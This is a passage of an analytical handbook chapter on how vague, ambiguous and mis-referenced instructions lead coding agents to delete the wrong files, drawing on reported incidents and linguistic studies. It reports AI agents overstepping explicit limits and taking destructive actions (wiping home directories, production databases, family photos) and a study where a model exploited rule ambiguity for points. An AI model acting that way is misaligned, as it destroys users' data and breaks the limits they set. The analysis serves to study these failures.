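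Much of the doubt about whether a file is "unused" is ordinary ignorance. Some programs build a file's name at run time and then load the file, so a search for the name finds nothing even though the program needs the file. Anyone who understood the program could settle the question. But two people could know everything about a script that an accountant runs once a year and still disagree about whether it is unused in October. Only this second case is vague in the handbook's sense, because no investigation would settle it. A careful agent can reduce its ignorance by looking further, but when the word itself is vague, the user has to decide.

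"Temporary" describes what somebody intended for a file, and a folder name such as `tmp` is only a sign of that intention. The customer list in `tmp/import.csv` is clearly temporary, because its owner means to delete it after the import. Deleting it halfway through the import would still be a mistake. An instruction to delete temporary files leaves out when to delete them, even when "temporary" isn't vague, as in this case.

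Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on the company's investigation of a handful of reports that the model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when the model had full access to the computer without a sandbox, a barrier that limits which files a program can reach. The model tried to set up a temporary folder by changing HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder. It then deleted the real personal folder by mistake, which was clearly not a borderline case of a temporary folder.

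Precise terms don't prevent such losses either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) lists 290 public reports of agents misusing files or of weaknesses that would let them. In one, a user asked Claude Code to remove a directory only if it was empty, and the agent deleted it along with the unique files inside. The agent broke an explicit condition, even though "empty" has a clear meaning. In another, OpenAI's agent Codex deleted a 2,200-line file that it deemed unnecessary. This was probably overreach rather than a misreading of the vague word "unnecessary", because the paper describes the agent as acting autonomously.

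### Technical words with two senses

"Commit" is a better example of lexical ambiguity. In Git, committing changes means recording them in the project's history. Zhong and colleagues also built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user approves them. They call applying the approved changes a commit too. In one performance test, they made a Git commit for each set of changes to a program, then committed everything to the underlying file system. "Ann committed her changes and so did Ben" sounds wrong if Ann recorded hers in Git and Ben applied his in YoloFS.

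This could cause a user to lose work. Git keeps its history in ordinary files, so YoloFS holds back a Git commit along with the agent's other changes. If the agent reports that it has committed the work, a user who takes this in the YoloFS sense might think the changes are safely in place, discard what remains of the session, and lose both the changes and Git's record of them. The word is less risky in an instruction to the agent. YoloFS doesn't let agents commit in its own sense, so "commit your changes" can only mean a Git commit.

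"Build" follows the handbook's regular pattern in which one word names both a process and its product. "Make the build faster" might be a request to generate the program in less time or to make the generated program run faster. Making the program run faster often takes extra work during generation, so an agent that chose the wrong sense could make the user's problem worse.

Berry and colleagues also list "and" as ambiguous, because it can join simultaneous events, successive events, conditions that must all hold, or items in no particular order. They recommend writing "and then" when the order matters. For example, "Copy the photos to the new folder and delete the old one" is safe only if the agent finishes copying before it deletes the old folder.

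The adjective "clean" has a meaning in Git that the verb "clean up" does not. Git users call their working files clean when there are no changes left to commit, so "The repo is clean, but it needs cleaning up" makes sense to a programmer. This ambiguity may have contributed to the incident in one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, in which Codex discarded a user's unrelated, uncommitted changes for the sake of a "clean" pull request (a proposal to merge a set of changes into the main code). In the everyday sense, a clean pull request contains only relevant changes, and the agent could have produced one by leaving out the user's other work. Discarding that work instead made the user's files clean in Git's sense. But it is unclear who first used the word, and the agent may just have taken a shortcut.

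The identity test fails for "pagination". Suppose a user asks for pagination on a long list of products, expecting numbered pages, and the agent builds infinite scroll, which loads more products as the reader moves down. To a server programmer, pagination usually means sending results in batches, which both designs do. To an interface designer, it usually means numbered pages as opposed to infinite scroll. If Ann built one and Ben the other, the programmer would accept "Ann added pagination and so did Ben", but the designer would object. The programmer's approval does not rule out the narrow sense, because the broad sense includes it.

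The agent's choice would be a case of generality if both sides had the broad sense in mind, and a word-sense error if the user meant the narrow one. A log of the conversation may not show which it was. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of misalignment between developers and agents, includes instructions for analysing logs that call for a record of what the developer wanted, how the agent diverged and how the developer corrected it, without inferring intent beyond what is explicit. An analyst following these instructions could record the infinite scroll as a failure without knowing how either side understood "pagination".

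### Requests to archive, rename or move

Some agents have deleted files, or proposed deleting them, when the user asked for something much milder. In Zhong and colleagues' reports, Claude Code was reorganizing folders and deleted years of teaching resources instead of archiving the files it couldn't categorize. GitHub Copilot deleted a directory instead of renaming it, and in another case proposed deleting a folder when the user had asked it to move one file. Zhong and colleagues class the archiving and renaming cases as errors in which the model pursued the wrong goal.

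These are unlikely to be word-sense errors. "Archive" has two technical senses, putting files into long-term storage and packing them into a single compressed file. An agent that packed the teaching resources when their owner wanted a separate folder would have chosen the wrong sense. But neither sense means "delete", and "rename" and "move" can't mean that either.

Some of these losses more likely happened because a procedure failed halfway. An agent can move a file by copying it to the new location and deleting the original. If the copy fails and the agent carries on, it deletes the only copy. In the forum post *More deleting my files*, a user of the coding tool Cursor describes asking the agent to put some files into a parent folder. The agent tried to recreate the files, failed, and deleted the originals. In one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, Anthropic's agent Cowork copied empty placeholders,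 because the actual documents were in iCloud, and then deleted 110 legal documents. In both cases the agent seems to have understood the request but carried it out badly. The cause remains unclear in the archive and rename cases.

Even when an instruction says "delete", an agent can delete the wrong thing. In the forum post *CODEX deletes entire file on accident. Says '..my mistake.'*, a user describes asking the agent to delete one function and losing the whole file.

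In one report that comes closer to a misreading, Claude repeatedly took a user's ambiguous feedback as an instruction to delete files and parts of a document. Zhong and colleagues do not quote the feedback in their list, so the ambiguity may have been in a word, a pronoun or something the user implied.

### Requests to clean up or organize

If serious losses often happened because "clean up" is so general, some reports should describe agents that deleted branches when the user wanted formatting. Zhong and colleagues list at least seven losses during cleaning or clearing, counting two reports about Google's Antigravity agent and a D: drive as one event.

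| Task | What the agent deleted | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Clear a project's cache | The contents of a whole drive | Faulty handling of quotation marks in a folder's location |
| Clean up packages in an old repo | The user's home directory | A stray reference to that directory in the command |
| Clean up a project | The user's home directory | A file name, "~", that is also shorthand for that directory |
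| Clean up a merge conflict | The user's home directory | Not stated |
| Clean up a folder on Windows | The contents of the whole workspace | A command garbled between several command-line programs |
| Clean up duplicate files | 90% of the project | Not stated, though the user had turned off protection against deletion |
| Cleanup in a Git project | A backup of the project's history | Not stated |

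No reasonable reading of "clean up a merge conflict" includes erasing someone's home directory. In four of the seven cases, the reported cause is a faulty command that affected the wrong files. The CyberSec Guru, a security site, likewise blames a quoting error for a loss that occurred after a user asked Claude Code to clear an application's cache.

The packages case is more complicated than the table suggests. In *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, the user says they asked Claude to "clean up my packages in an old repo". The agent ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, which deletes the listed folders and their contents without confirmation. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation generated by Claude, according to which the agent included the home directory, `~/`, by accident. Whether to delete the first three folders was a question of interpretation, since cleaning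 up packages does not obviously include deleting tests or plans. But the greater harm came from deleting the home directory, which erased most of the user's files.

The deleted backup is the loss most likely to have come from the generality of "clean up". People often remove backups when they clean up, and Google's Gemini agent might have treated this one as clutter. It contained local history that the user could then recover only from a separate disk snapshot. Even in this case, it is unclear whether the user requested the cleanup or the agent started it.

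Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes another cleanup that went wrong when an agent changed its plan. A developer named Grigorev expected Claude to finish removing duplicate cloud resources before consulting a file that described the intended setup. Once Claude had the file, it used the infrastructure tool Terraform to destroy the existing setup so that it could rebuild it correctly. This wiped two live websites, including a database with two and a half years of records, which Amazon's support staff helped restore within about a day. The request to remove duplicates was fairly specific, and the damage came from applying a destructive command to everything in the description.

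The reports probably understate how often agents choose an unwanted kind of cleaning. Zhong and colleagues looked for misuse of files, and few people would publish a complaint about an agent that formatted code when they wanted it to remove a branch. Zhong and colleagues also excluded cases in which the user explicitly requested the destructive action. That may have removed some disputes about vague words, such as when a user asked an agent to delete old files and it deleted one that seemed recent enough to keep.

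"Organize" is as general as "clean up", and a user gave Claude Cowork this instruction in a widely reported case from February 2026. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* describes how the developer Nick Davidov asked the agent to organize his wife's desktop, and it deleted a folder with fifteen years of family photos. The photos were not in the computer's trash, and Davidov couldn't find them in iCloud until Apple's support staff told him how to restore an earlier backup.

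A person could organize a desktop by sorting files into folders, renaming them or throwing some away, so the instruction left a great deal open. But in a screenshot that Davidov shared, the agent explained that its script had deleted what it took to be a separate, empty folder. If that account is right, the agent made a grounding error, because it applied a reasonable step to the wrong folder. Its understanding of "organize" would have been ordinary, since people often delete empty folders after sorting the files that were in them. A model's account of its own mistake may be inaccurate, however, and Landymore cites no independent analysis of the commands.

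## Sentence structure and logical scope

A sentence can have two meanings even if every word in it has only one. To follow the instruction "Delete the backups of the databases that we replaced last month," an agent has to decide whether "that we replaced last month" describes the backups or the databases. If the user replaced the backups, newer copies exist and deleting the old ones loses little. If the user replaced the databases, their backups may be the only record of the old data.

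### Attachment

This is an attachment ambiguity, because "that we replaced last month" can describe either "backups" (high attachment) or the nearer noun, "databases" (low attachment). English speakers usually prefer low attachment. In *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution* (2025), people chose high attachment about 20% of the time in ambiguous English sentences, and language models about 10% of the time. A model would therefore usually take the clause to describe the databases, as most people would, and misread a user who meant the backups.

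Models' readings match people's less often in some languages other than English. *Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity Resolution in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Korean speakers prefer high attachment, but every model tested chose it less than 15% of the time. In Spanish, where people preferred low attachment, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose high attachment in over 80% of cases. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but they show that a model's preference in English may not carry over when an instruction is translated.

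People also use their knowledge of the world to choose between readings. In "No one has seen a pig with wings", an example from Berry and colleagues, "with wings" could grammatically modify "seen", but nobody uses wings to see. An agent can sometimes find the relevant knowledge by inspecting the material it is working on. "Fix the pages with the new template" could mean repairing pages that already use the template, or using the template to repair them. If the agent finds that no page uses the template yet, only the second reading makes sense.

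*Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) tested whether models use plausibility in this way. The Turkish test sentences allowed both attachments, but one described a more plausible event. Human participants, answering under time pressure, shifted strongly towards the more plausible reading. Karakaş then compared the probabilities that Turkish and multilingual models gave to continuations matching each reading. Plausibility shifted these probabilities only weakly, inconsistently or in the wrong direction. Such probabilities measure only a model's first guess, and an agent that inspects the files and reasons about the request may do better.

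*Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models* (2025) studies how Google's model Gemma-2 writes "with" phrases. The model had to complete a phrase in a context where both kinds of "with" were plausible. The results show which kind it tends to write, but the model might read a user's "with" differently.

### Old logs and backups

Suppose a user tells an agent to "delete old logs and backups" in a folder that holds 40 old logs, 10 old backups and 25 current backups. "Old" may describe both nouns or only the first.

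| Reading | Old logs | Old backups | Current backups | Files deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old logs and old backups | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Old logs and all backups | 40 | 10 | 25 | 75 |

This is a coordination ambiguity. Most readers would probably guess that the user wants to keep the current backups, so the phrase may be innocuous by Chantree's standard. But a user who has just copied the backups to another machine might well want all 35 deleted. The user can avoid the ambiguity by writing "old logs and old backups" for the narrower meaning or "all backups and any old logs" for the wider one.

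Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Ambiguity*, give a database request with the same structure, "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas." In their database, the answer has two rows if the price applies to both the programs and the spas, and six if it applies only to the programs. They call this an attachment ambiguity, whereas Berry and colleagues would class it as coordination. The example comes from *AMBROSIA* (2024), a collection of database questions that treats both attachment and scope as matters of grammatical structure.

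Yin and colleagues built a system called AIR to find such cases. It prompts a model for the most likely reading of a request, then for a different one. It turns each reading into a database query and runs both. If the results differ, AIR shows both to the user and has the user choose the intended one. An agent could do something similar before a deletion by listing the files that each reading covers. In the example above, one list would have 50 files and the other 75, and the 25 extra files would all be current backups.

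The researchers tested AIR on 440 AMBROSIA questions, of which 131 were ambiguous. With prompting alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote queries that produced every correct result for 59% of the questions. AIR, using the same model, did so for 75.8%. These figures include the unambiguous questions, so the failures include both missed readings and ordinary mistakes in writing queries. For ambiguous questions alone, Yin and colleagues cite a test in which a prompted model with 235 billion parameters found 46.2% of the correct results. A model that found one of two readings every time would score about the same.

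AIR also finds ambiguities that people would dismiss. One request was for all horror films and also for thrillers with a budget of 20 million. AIR suggested that the budget might apply to the horror films too, although the "all" makes this unlikely. AIR returned exactly the right set of results for only 49.1% of the questions. Some of the other answers were still reasonable, because the scoring gave no credit for a correct answer with an extra column.

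### "And" together with "or"

Coordination can also be ambiguous when a sentence mixes "and" with "or". In a requirement that Berry and colleagues take from Davis, an aircraft must raise an alert if it is non-friendly and has an unknown mission or could enter restricted airspace within five minutes. If "non-friendly" applies to both of the other conditions, a friendly aircraft never raises an alert. If it applies only to the unknown mission, a friendly aircraft raises an alert whenever it could enter restricted airspace within five minutes.

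Most programming languages group "and" before "or", but Berry and colleagues warn against assuming this rule in ordinary language. An agent that turns an instruction into code could easily apply it anyway. If told to "delete files that are empty and untracked or older than a year", it might write a condition that deletes a two-year-old file full of data. If the user meant "empty" to apply to both alternatives, that file should have been kept.

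Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested models on rules that combine "and" with "or". In one card game, a player earned 10 points if a card was diamond-shaped and had a white background or had the letter H, and 90 points otherwise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a black, heart-shaped card with an H. If "and" groups first, the H is enough and the card earns 10 points. If "or" groups first, the card must also be diamond-shaped, so it earns 90. In its written reasoning, the model started with the 10-point reading, then set out both groupings and chose the one worth 90 because the prompt had told it to get as many points as possible.

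The researchers paired each rule with a copy that swapped the two payoffs. A model that always grouped the words the same way would average 50 on a scale where 100 meant always choosing the more profitable reading. Larger models generally scored above 50, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, though still far below 100. When the card left only one possible answer, GPT-4o was right 99.7% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 93%. The stronger models could thus follow the rules, and they sometimes picked a grouping because it was more profitable.

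Choi and colleagues argue that these models exploited the ambiguity despite understanding the other side's intent. But in the card game, they tested this understanding by asking the models whether the opponent would prefer the player to get fewer points. Any opponent would, whatever the rule was meant to say, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model knew the intended grouping. The result still matters for agents because noticing an ambiguity doesn't ensure that an agent will follow the intended reading. If a user has also asked for as much free disk space as possible, an agent has a reason to delete 75 files when the user meant 50.

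### Missing words

An elliptical ambiguity occurs when it is unclear whether a sentence leaves something out, or what it leaves out. The handbook's example, "Perot knows a richer man than Trump", can mean that the man is richer than Trump, or that he is richer than any man Trump knows. Similarly, "Send Ann updates more often than Ben" can mean that the agent should update Ann more often than it updates Ben, or more often than Ben updates her.

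Leaving part of a condition unstated can do more damage. Suppose a user writes "If the tests pass, merge the branch if Ann has approved it. If not, delete it", and the tests pass before Ann has seen the branch. If "if not" means "if the tests fail", the agent should leave the branch alone, but if it means "if Ann has not approved it", the agent should delete working code that is awaiting review. The user can prevent this by repeating the condition in full. Ribeiro found no ambiguous "than" or "if so" in the three specifications she searched, but people probably write instructions to an agent more hastily than specifications.

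### "Every", "a" and "not"

In a scope ambiguity, the grammatical structure can stay the same while the logic changes. "Save every report to a folder" has these two logical forms:

1. ∀x (Report(x) → ∃y (Folder(y) ∧ SavedTo(x, y)))
2. ∃y (Folder(y) ∧ ∀x (Report(x) → SavedTo(x, y)))

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", → means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". In the first formula, each report goes to some folder, and different reports may go to different folders. In the second, there is one folder that all the reports go to.

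The order matters if twelve clients each have a report called `report.pdf`. An agent that saves them all to one folder under their original names may overwrite eleven of them. Even if the user wanted twelve folders, a single folder satisfies both formulas, because a folder that holds every report is also a folder for each one. The first formula allows separate folders but doesn't require them, so to be sure of getting them, the user has to write "save each report to its own folder".

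"Not" can interact with "all" in a similar way. "Don't delete all the logs" may forbid deleting any of them, or only forbid deleting the whole set. Under the second reading, an agent could delete 39 of 40 logs and still comply. A speaker can often make the meaning clear by stressing "all", but a typed instruction usually has no stress. "Don't delete any logs" and "keep at least one log" are both clear.

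Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, compared models with people on sentences such as "Every child climbed a tree" and "A child climbed every tree". They put each sentence after a story that fitted one reading or the other, and measured the probability that a model assigned to the sentence. English speakers tend to follow word order, so they take "Every child climbed a tree" to allow a different tree for each child, and "A child climbed every tree" to be about one child.

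In English, six of the seven models clearly preferred the same reading as people for "every … a". For "a … every", four of the seven preferred the opposite reading from people, in which different children climbed different trees, and the other three showed no clear preference. If an agent shared this tendency, a user who asked it to "have a script check every folder" might get a separate script for each folder instead of one script for all of them. But the models were small and old even in 2025, with at most seven billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about the agents people use now. The method also can't rule out that some other feature of a story made the sentence more or less probable.

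### Where "only" goes

The position of "only" can change what an instruction permits. "Delete only the log files in the staging folder" protects everything except those logs. "Delete log files only in the staging folder" protects logs elsewhere, but doesn't settle whether the agent may also delete other kinds of file. People often write "Only delete log files in the staging folder" for either meaning. Under the handbook's strict rule, it would mean the agent may delete the logs but not do anything else to them, such as compress them.

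An agent that always applied the strict rule would misunderstand many users, because people so often put "only" before the verb. Ribeiro found almost no ambiguous uses in her specifications, so context usually makes the meaning clear. When a deletion depends on how "only" is read, the user can also say what must stay, for example "Don't delete anything else."

### "Wrong scope" in studies of agents

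Requirements engineers borrowed the term "scope ambiguity" from linguistics, where "scope" concerns the logic of a sentence, such as whether "every" applies before "a". In studies of agents, "scope" often means how far an agent's actions reach. Zhong and colleagues label 50 of their 290 reports "wrong scope", meaning that the model understood the task but expanded it. Either problem can occur without the other, since an agent can expand a task after reading a sentence with only one logical form, or misread "every" and "a" without touching any extra files.

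In one of the 50 reports, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but the agent deleted all the project code. As Zhong and colleagues word the request, "only" limits the deletion to the agent's own files, and no other grouping of the words would include the rest of the code. If the agent had written the whole project in earlier sessions, there might be a dispute about which files counted as its own, but the sentence structure would still be clear. On the facts given, the agent broke an explicit limit, so this was a constraint violation.

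In another report, a user asked an agent to find a file in the project, and the agent searched the entire home directory. The phrase "in the project" can describe either the file or the place to search, but the difference doesn't matter in practice, because a file in the project can be found by searching the project. Neither reading calls for a search of the user's other folders. The agent may not have known where the project was, which would be a grounding error, or it may have searched too widely, which would be overreach.

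Zhong and colleagues paraphrase both requests, so the users' own sentences may have contained an ambiguity that the paraphrase removed. None of the agent mishaps described so far has been attributed to sentence structure. This is poor evidence that sentence structure rarely causes mishaps, because Zhong and colleagues were looking for misuse of files and did not set out to check whether instructions had a second meaning. Their categories for a model's errors include wrong goals, wrong scope, incorrect use of tools and ignored instructions, but not ambiguous wording. If an agent had deleted 75 files because it misread "old logs and backups", they would probably have filed the report under "wrong scope" or "wrong goal".

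Evidence from software projects is also thin. De Bruijn and Dekkers traced none of the issues they examined to sentence structure. However, the contractor in that project could resolve such questions in workshops, while an agent may start deleting files within seconds of reading the instruction.

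## What a word or name refers to

Suppose a user has two copies of a project on one computer and tells an agent to "delete the test folder". The words have their ordinary senses and the sentence has only one structure, but each copy has a test folder, so the agent has to work out which one the phrase refers to.

### Pronouns, descriptions and pointing words

An anaphor is a word or phrase that takes its reference from an earlier expression, called its antecedent. In Berry and colleagues' sentence about trucks that treat roads before "they" freeze, "they" is the anaphor, and a reader who knows why people salt roads in winter will take it to mean the roads.

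Background knowledge doesn't always settle what a pronoun refers to. In "Compare the test servers with the backups and delete them if they are out of date", "them" could mean the servers or the backups, because both can be out of date, so an agent could delete the wrong ones. *It Depends* (2025), a study of how language models resolve such references, bases its test questions on whether background knowledge settles the reference. If a passage mentions an owl and a drum, "it" in "Why can it fly?" must be the owl, but if the passage also mentions a helicopter, "it" could be the owl or the helicopter.

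Anaphors can refer to actions as well as things. In "Rename the settings file and archive the logs, then do the same on the server", "the same" may mean both steps or only the archiving.

"The test folder" is a definite description, a phrase that describes something and implies that the reader can tell which one the writer means. It works as an anaphor if the user has already mentioned the folder. Otherwise the agent has to look for a folder that fits the description.

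Deictic words such as "here", "now" and "this" refer to different things depending on the situation. Berry and colleagues compare them to pointers in the programming language C, which hold the location of something else. On this analogy, an anaphor is a pointer to a pointer, because it refers to another phrase, which refers to the thing itself.

An agent's situation can differ from its user's. "Save the results here" might refer to the folder the user has open or to the one the agent is working in, which changes as the agent moves around the project. "This branch" becomes ambiguous if the user switches branches in another window. An agent told in the evening to "archive today's logs" may not reach that step until after midnight, when "today's logs" refers to different files.

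### From a phrase to a file path

Someone reading a specification can understand "the server" without knowing the machine's address. An agent can't act until it has replaced the phrase with something exact, such as a file path, an account name or a network address. The phrase could therefore refer to things in the agent's environment as well as things mentioned in the text. A conversation may mention only one server, but the agent may find three when it lists the company's machines.

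*3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026), which is about agents acting in physical spaces, defines ambiguity relative to the scene. An instruction is unambiguous only if it picks out one object or a fixed set of objects, and its action has no conflicting interpretations. "Bring me the cup" is clear in a kitchen with one cup but becomes ambiguous if a second is added. The paper also counts "deal with the cup" as ambiguous, because the agent might set it upright, move it or throw it away. This case is closer to the generality of "clean up", since it is clear which cup is meant.

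Sometimes nothing in the environment fits the description. If there is no test folder, the agent could say so, create one, or use a folder called `test-data` instead. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which agents received requests with missing information, ambiguous references, or other faults. The agents tended to make up missing values for their tools rather than ask for them.

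### Which repo?

"The repo" can refer to several things even when a user is working on only one project. A team's Git project usually has a remote, which is a shared copy on a service such as GitHub. Each developer has a clone, a copy on their own computer that includes the project's history. The files the developer sees and edits are the clone's working copy.

Suppose a developer has committed a customer list by mistake and pushed it to the remote. An old clone that they no longer use also contains the list. They tell an agent to "remove `customers.csv` from the repo".

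| What "the repo" refers to | What the agent does | Where the list remains |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the current clone | Deletes the file | The clone's history, the remote and the old clone |
| The whole current clone | Deletes the file and rewrites the clone's history | The remote and the old clone |
| The remote | Rewrites the shared history | Both clones |
| The old clone | Deletes the file and rewrites that clone's history | The current clone and the remote |

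If the developer is worried about privacy, deleting the file from the working copy leaves the list available to everyone with access to the remote. If they only want the file out of the way, rewriting the shared history would disrupt their colleagues' work for no reason.

The ambiguity between the working copy and the whole clone is partly lexical, because programmers use "repo" for both the visible files and the stored history. The ambiguity between the two clones is purely referential, since the word has the same sense for each. An agent can often tell which clone the user means from the folder it is running in. Users normally launch a coding agent in a project's folder, as Zhong and colleagues describe, so "the repo" most likely means the clone there. The agent still can't tell from the folder whether the user also wants it to change the remote.

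In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user suspects that their own wording led Codex to delete a folder outside the project. They had asked the agent to "inspect the repo and clean source-control hygiene", and to deal with things such as "local storage/runtime artifacts that should not be committed". "Local storage" could mean a folder elsewhere on the computer where the program keeps its data. But the rest of the instruction is about what belongs in the repo, and a folder outside it would not normally be part of a commit. This may be a case of referential ambiguity, though the user's post doesn't establish how the agent chose the folder.

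### People and models building with blocks

Someone who notices two possible referents can ask which one is meant. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) compares how often people and language models do this, using written dialogues between pairs of people playing a building game in Minecraft. One player, the Architect, could see a target structure but not build it. The other, the Builder, placed coloured blocks following the Architect's instructions.

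Experts had already annotated the references in 100 of the dialogues. These included 24 ambiguous references to part of the conversation and 16 to something in the block world, such as "the red end" when there were two red ends. Madge and colleagues added another project's annotations, which marked the questions people had asked.

The researchers found only one case in which a later clarification question came close to asking about one of the ambiguous phrases. The players asked 182 clarification questions in the 100 dialogues, but typically about details that the Architect had left out. One Builder, told to add two blocks but not what colour they should be, asked "what color blocks?" That instruction was underspecified rather than ambiguous, since it was clear where the blocks should go.

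In most cases there was little reason to ask. When an Architect says "that's perfect", it hardly matters whether "that" refers to the last block or the whole structure. These ambiguities are innocuous in Chantree's sense.

For the comparison, Madge and colleagues gave several models the conversation up to each point of interest and had them reply. One person judged whether each reply contained a question about the ambiguity for the 16 ambiguous references to the block world.

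| Who replied | Relevant questions |
|---|---|
| Human players | 0 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | 0 |
| Llama 2, told to think step by step | 1 |
| Llama 2, shown an example of step-by-step thinking | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8 billion) | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 5 |

The models asked questions more often than people did, and prompting Llama 2 to reason made it ask more. But even Llama 3.3 asked no relevant question about at least 11 of the 16 phrases. It also asked the most questions overall, 383 across all the points tested, so its score may partly reflect a general tendency to ask.

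Guessing sometimes caused extra work. When one Architect referred to "the previous one", the Builder acted at once and chose the wrong block. The Architect replied "not the one you just placed", and the Builder corrected the structure, then asked "like that?" At the same point, a model generated a question about which of two interpretations was right. In another dialogue, the Architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", and the Builder later had to revise a lot of work. For this instruction, a model generated a question about whether the Architect meant a mirror image.

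Nobody answered the models' questions, and the models did not go on to build anything, so it is uncertain how much the questions would have helped. The models were also small or old by current standards, and 16 phrases are too few to rank the models reliably.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) cites research with the opposite result, in which language models given ambiguous questions asked for clarification less often than people did. The setting probably explains much of the difference. A Minecraft player can place a block, see whether the Architect objects, and remove it if necessary. Several of the Builders did this, asking "like that?" after they had acted, but the models did not. Acting first and checking afterwards is sensible when mistakes are easy to undo, but not when a user wants one of two databases deleted and it is unclear which. People also can't be relied on to notice that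 they are guessing, since the ambiguous pronoun in Frattini and colleagues' experiment caused errors without noticeably slowing readers down.

### Clear references, wrong targets

An agent makes a grounding error when it knows exactly what the user means but writes a path or command that acts on something other than what the agent expects.

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked it to make eleven repairs to software for analysing stock-options data. Claude Code was supposed to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. The eleventh required a new "mirror", a copy of the files for testing.

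The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to folders elsewhere. These pointed to the developer's live files. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to clear it. That script followed the junctions and deleted 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror. It also destroyed the stored contents and history in the local Git repository, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files.

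The agent's script had a safeguard meant to keep the deletion inside the mirror, but the reports differ on why it failed. TechRadar says the safeguard protected the junctions themselves but not the folders beneath them. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* says it guarded against symbolic links, another kind of pointer to a file or folder, and that a junction is not technically a symbolic link.

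No phrase in the reported instruction had two plausible referents. The developer and the agent both took "the originals" to mean the live files, and the agent meant to delete only the old mirror. But each live file had two paths, one through its real folder and one through the mirror, and the agent didn't realise that both led to the same file. This resembles the video-shop specification that called the same object a "video" and a "tape", and is the reverse of referential ambiguity, in which one phrase could refer to two things.

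The incident was also a constraint violation, because the agent broke an explicit limit. It did so by making a grounding error, and there is no sign that it disregarded or misunderstood the limit.

Software that doesn't read ordinary language can make the same mistake. In Apache's *Bug 66293* (2022), a user of the build tool Ant describes a script that deletes a folder called `build`. The script is set not to follow symbolic links, but the folder contains a junction to the program's source files, and Ant deletes a source file through it. MITRE warns in its public catalogue of software weaknesses that junctions can lead a program to files outside the intended location.

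Guillemot (2026), in *Bad news*, describes a case from August in which he asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable to give each of his agents its own part of `/tmp`, a folder for temporary files, so that their leftovers would not fill the disk. When he complained that the script was too complicated, Fable started a review he had not requested. Anthropic's safety system then switched the work to Opus 5 and later to an older model, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 pointed out that a symbolic link in `/tmp` could lead to deletions elsewhere. It wrote a script meant to delete only things in `/tmp`, tested it by trying to delete Guillemot's home directory, and deleted the directory.

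Guillemot says simply that the safeguard didn't work. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports instead that the script correctly identified the home directory as dangerous, but a cleanup step at the end of the test reused the test's variable name. The variable apparently still held the location of the home directory, so the cleanup deleted it. Guillemot later recovered most of his data from sources such as Git and the agents' session logs.

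A reused variable name is a little like a pronoun with two antecedents. Someone reading the script might expect the name in the cleanup step to mean a folder created for the test, but when the script runs, the name refers only to whatever the program last stored in it. The agent had written both uses of the name itself. Guillemot's request to limit temporary files did not mention his home directory, so the agent could not have arrived at that directory by misreading the request.

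In another August case, two ways of writing the same path may have confused an agent. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a user who asked for a backup on a Windows computer. The agent was using Unix-style commands, which write the folder `C:\Users` as `/c/Users`. It apparently mistook the unfamiliar path for a misplaced backup and deleted it, along with everything in the user's profile folder.

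The file called "~" in one of Zhong and colleagues' reports is closer to real ambiguity. An unquoted "~" is also shorthand for the home directory of whoever runs the command, so it works rather like a deictic word. The command `rm -rf ~` deletes the home directory, while `rm -rf ./~` deletes only the item called "~" in the current folder. The agent had identified the right file to delete but didn't escape the character. Zhong and colleagues count this among 27 reports in which the model understood its task but used a tool incorrectly.

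Some errors of this kind don't involve a confusing name. Lautier reports in *Claude Code vide le disque C d'un utilisateur, son NAS le sauve* that Claude Code emptied a user's C: drive in October because it had built a PowerShell command incorrectly.

All these accounts rest largely on what users said about their own losses. The September and backup stories come from Reddit posts, the first of which has since disappeared. The news coverage cites no independent examination of the logs. The published explanations conflict about how the commands failed in both the junction and home directory cases, but none of the reports suggests that the agent misunderstood which files the user wanted to keep.

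### Whether this is software-engineering ambiguity

These incidents might seem to fit Schneider, Martin and Tsai's class of software-engineering ambiguity, which only a reader who knows the domain can spot. An agent that doesn't know about a junction is like the reader who doesn't know about the waves in the tank.

In the tank example, the requirement was to shut off the pumps if the water level stayed above 100 metres for more than four seconds. Berry and colleagues list four interpretations, which use the mean, the median, the root mean square (a kind of average that gives more weight to high values) or the minimum level over the last four seconds. The engineers assumed the minimum without noticing the others. In still water, all four give the same result. With large waves, the level keeps dipping below 100 metres, so under their reading the pumps may keep running when the tank is dangerously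 full.

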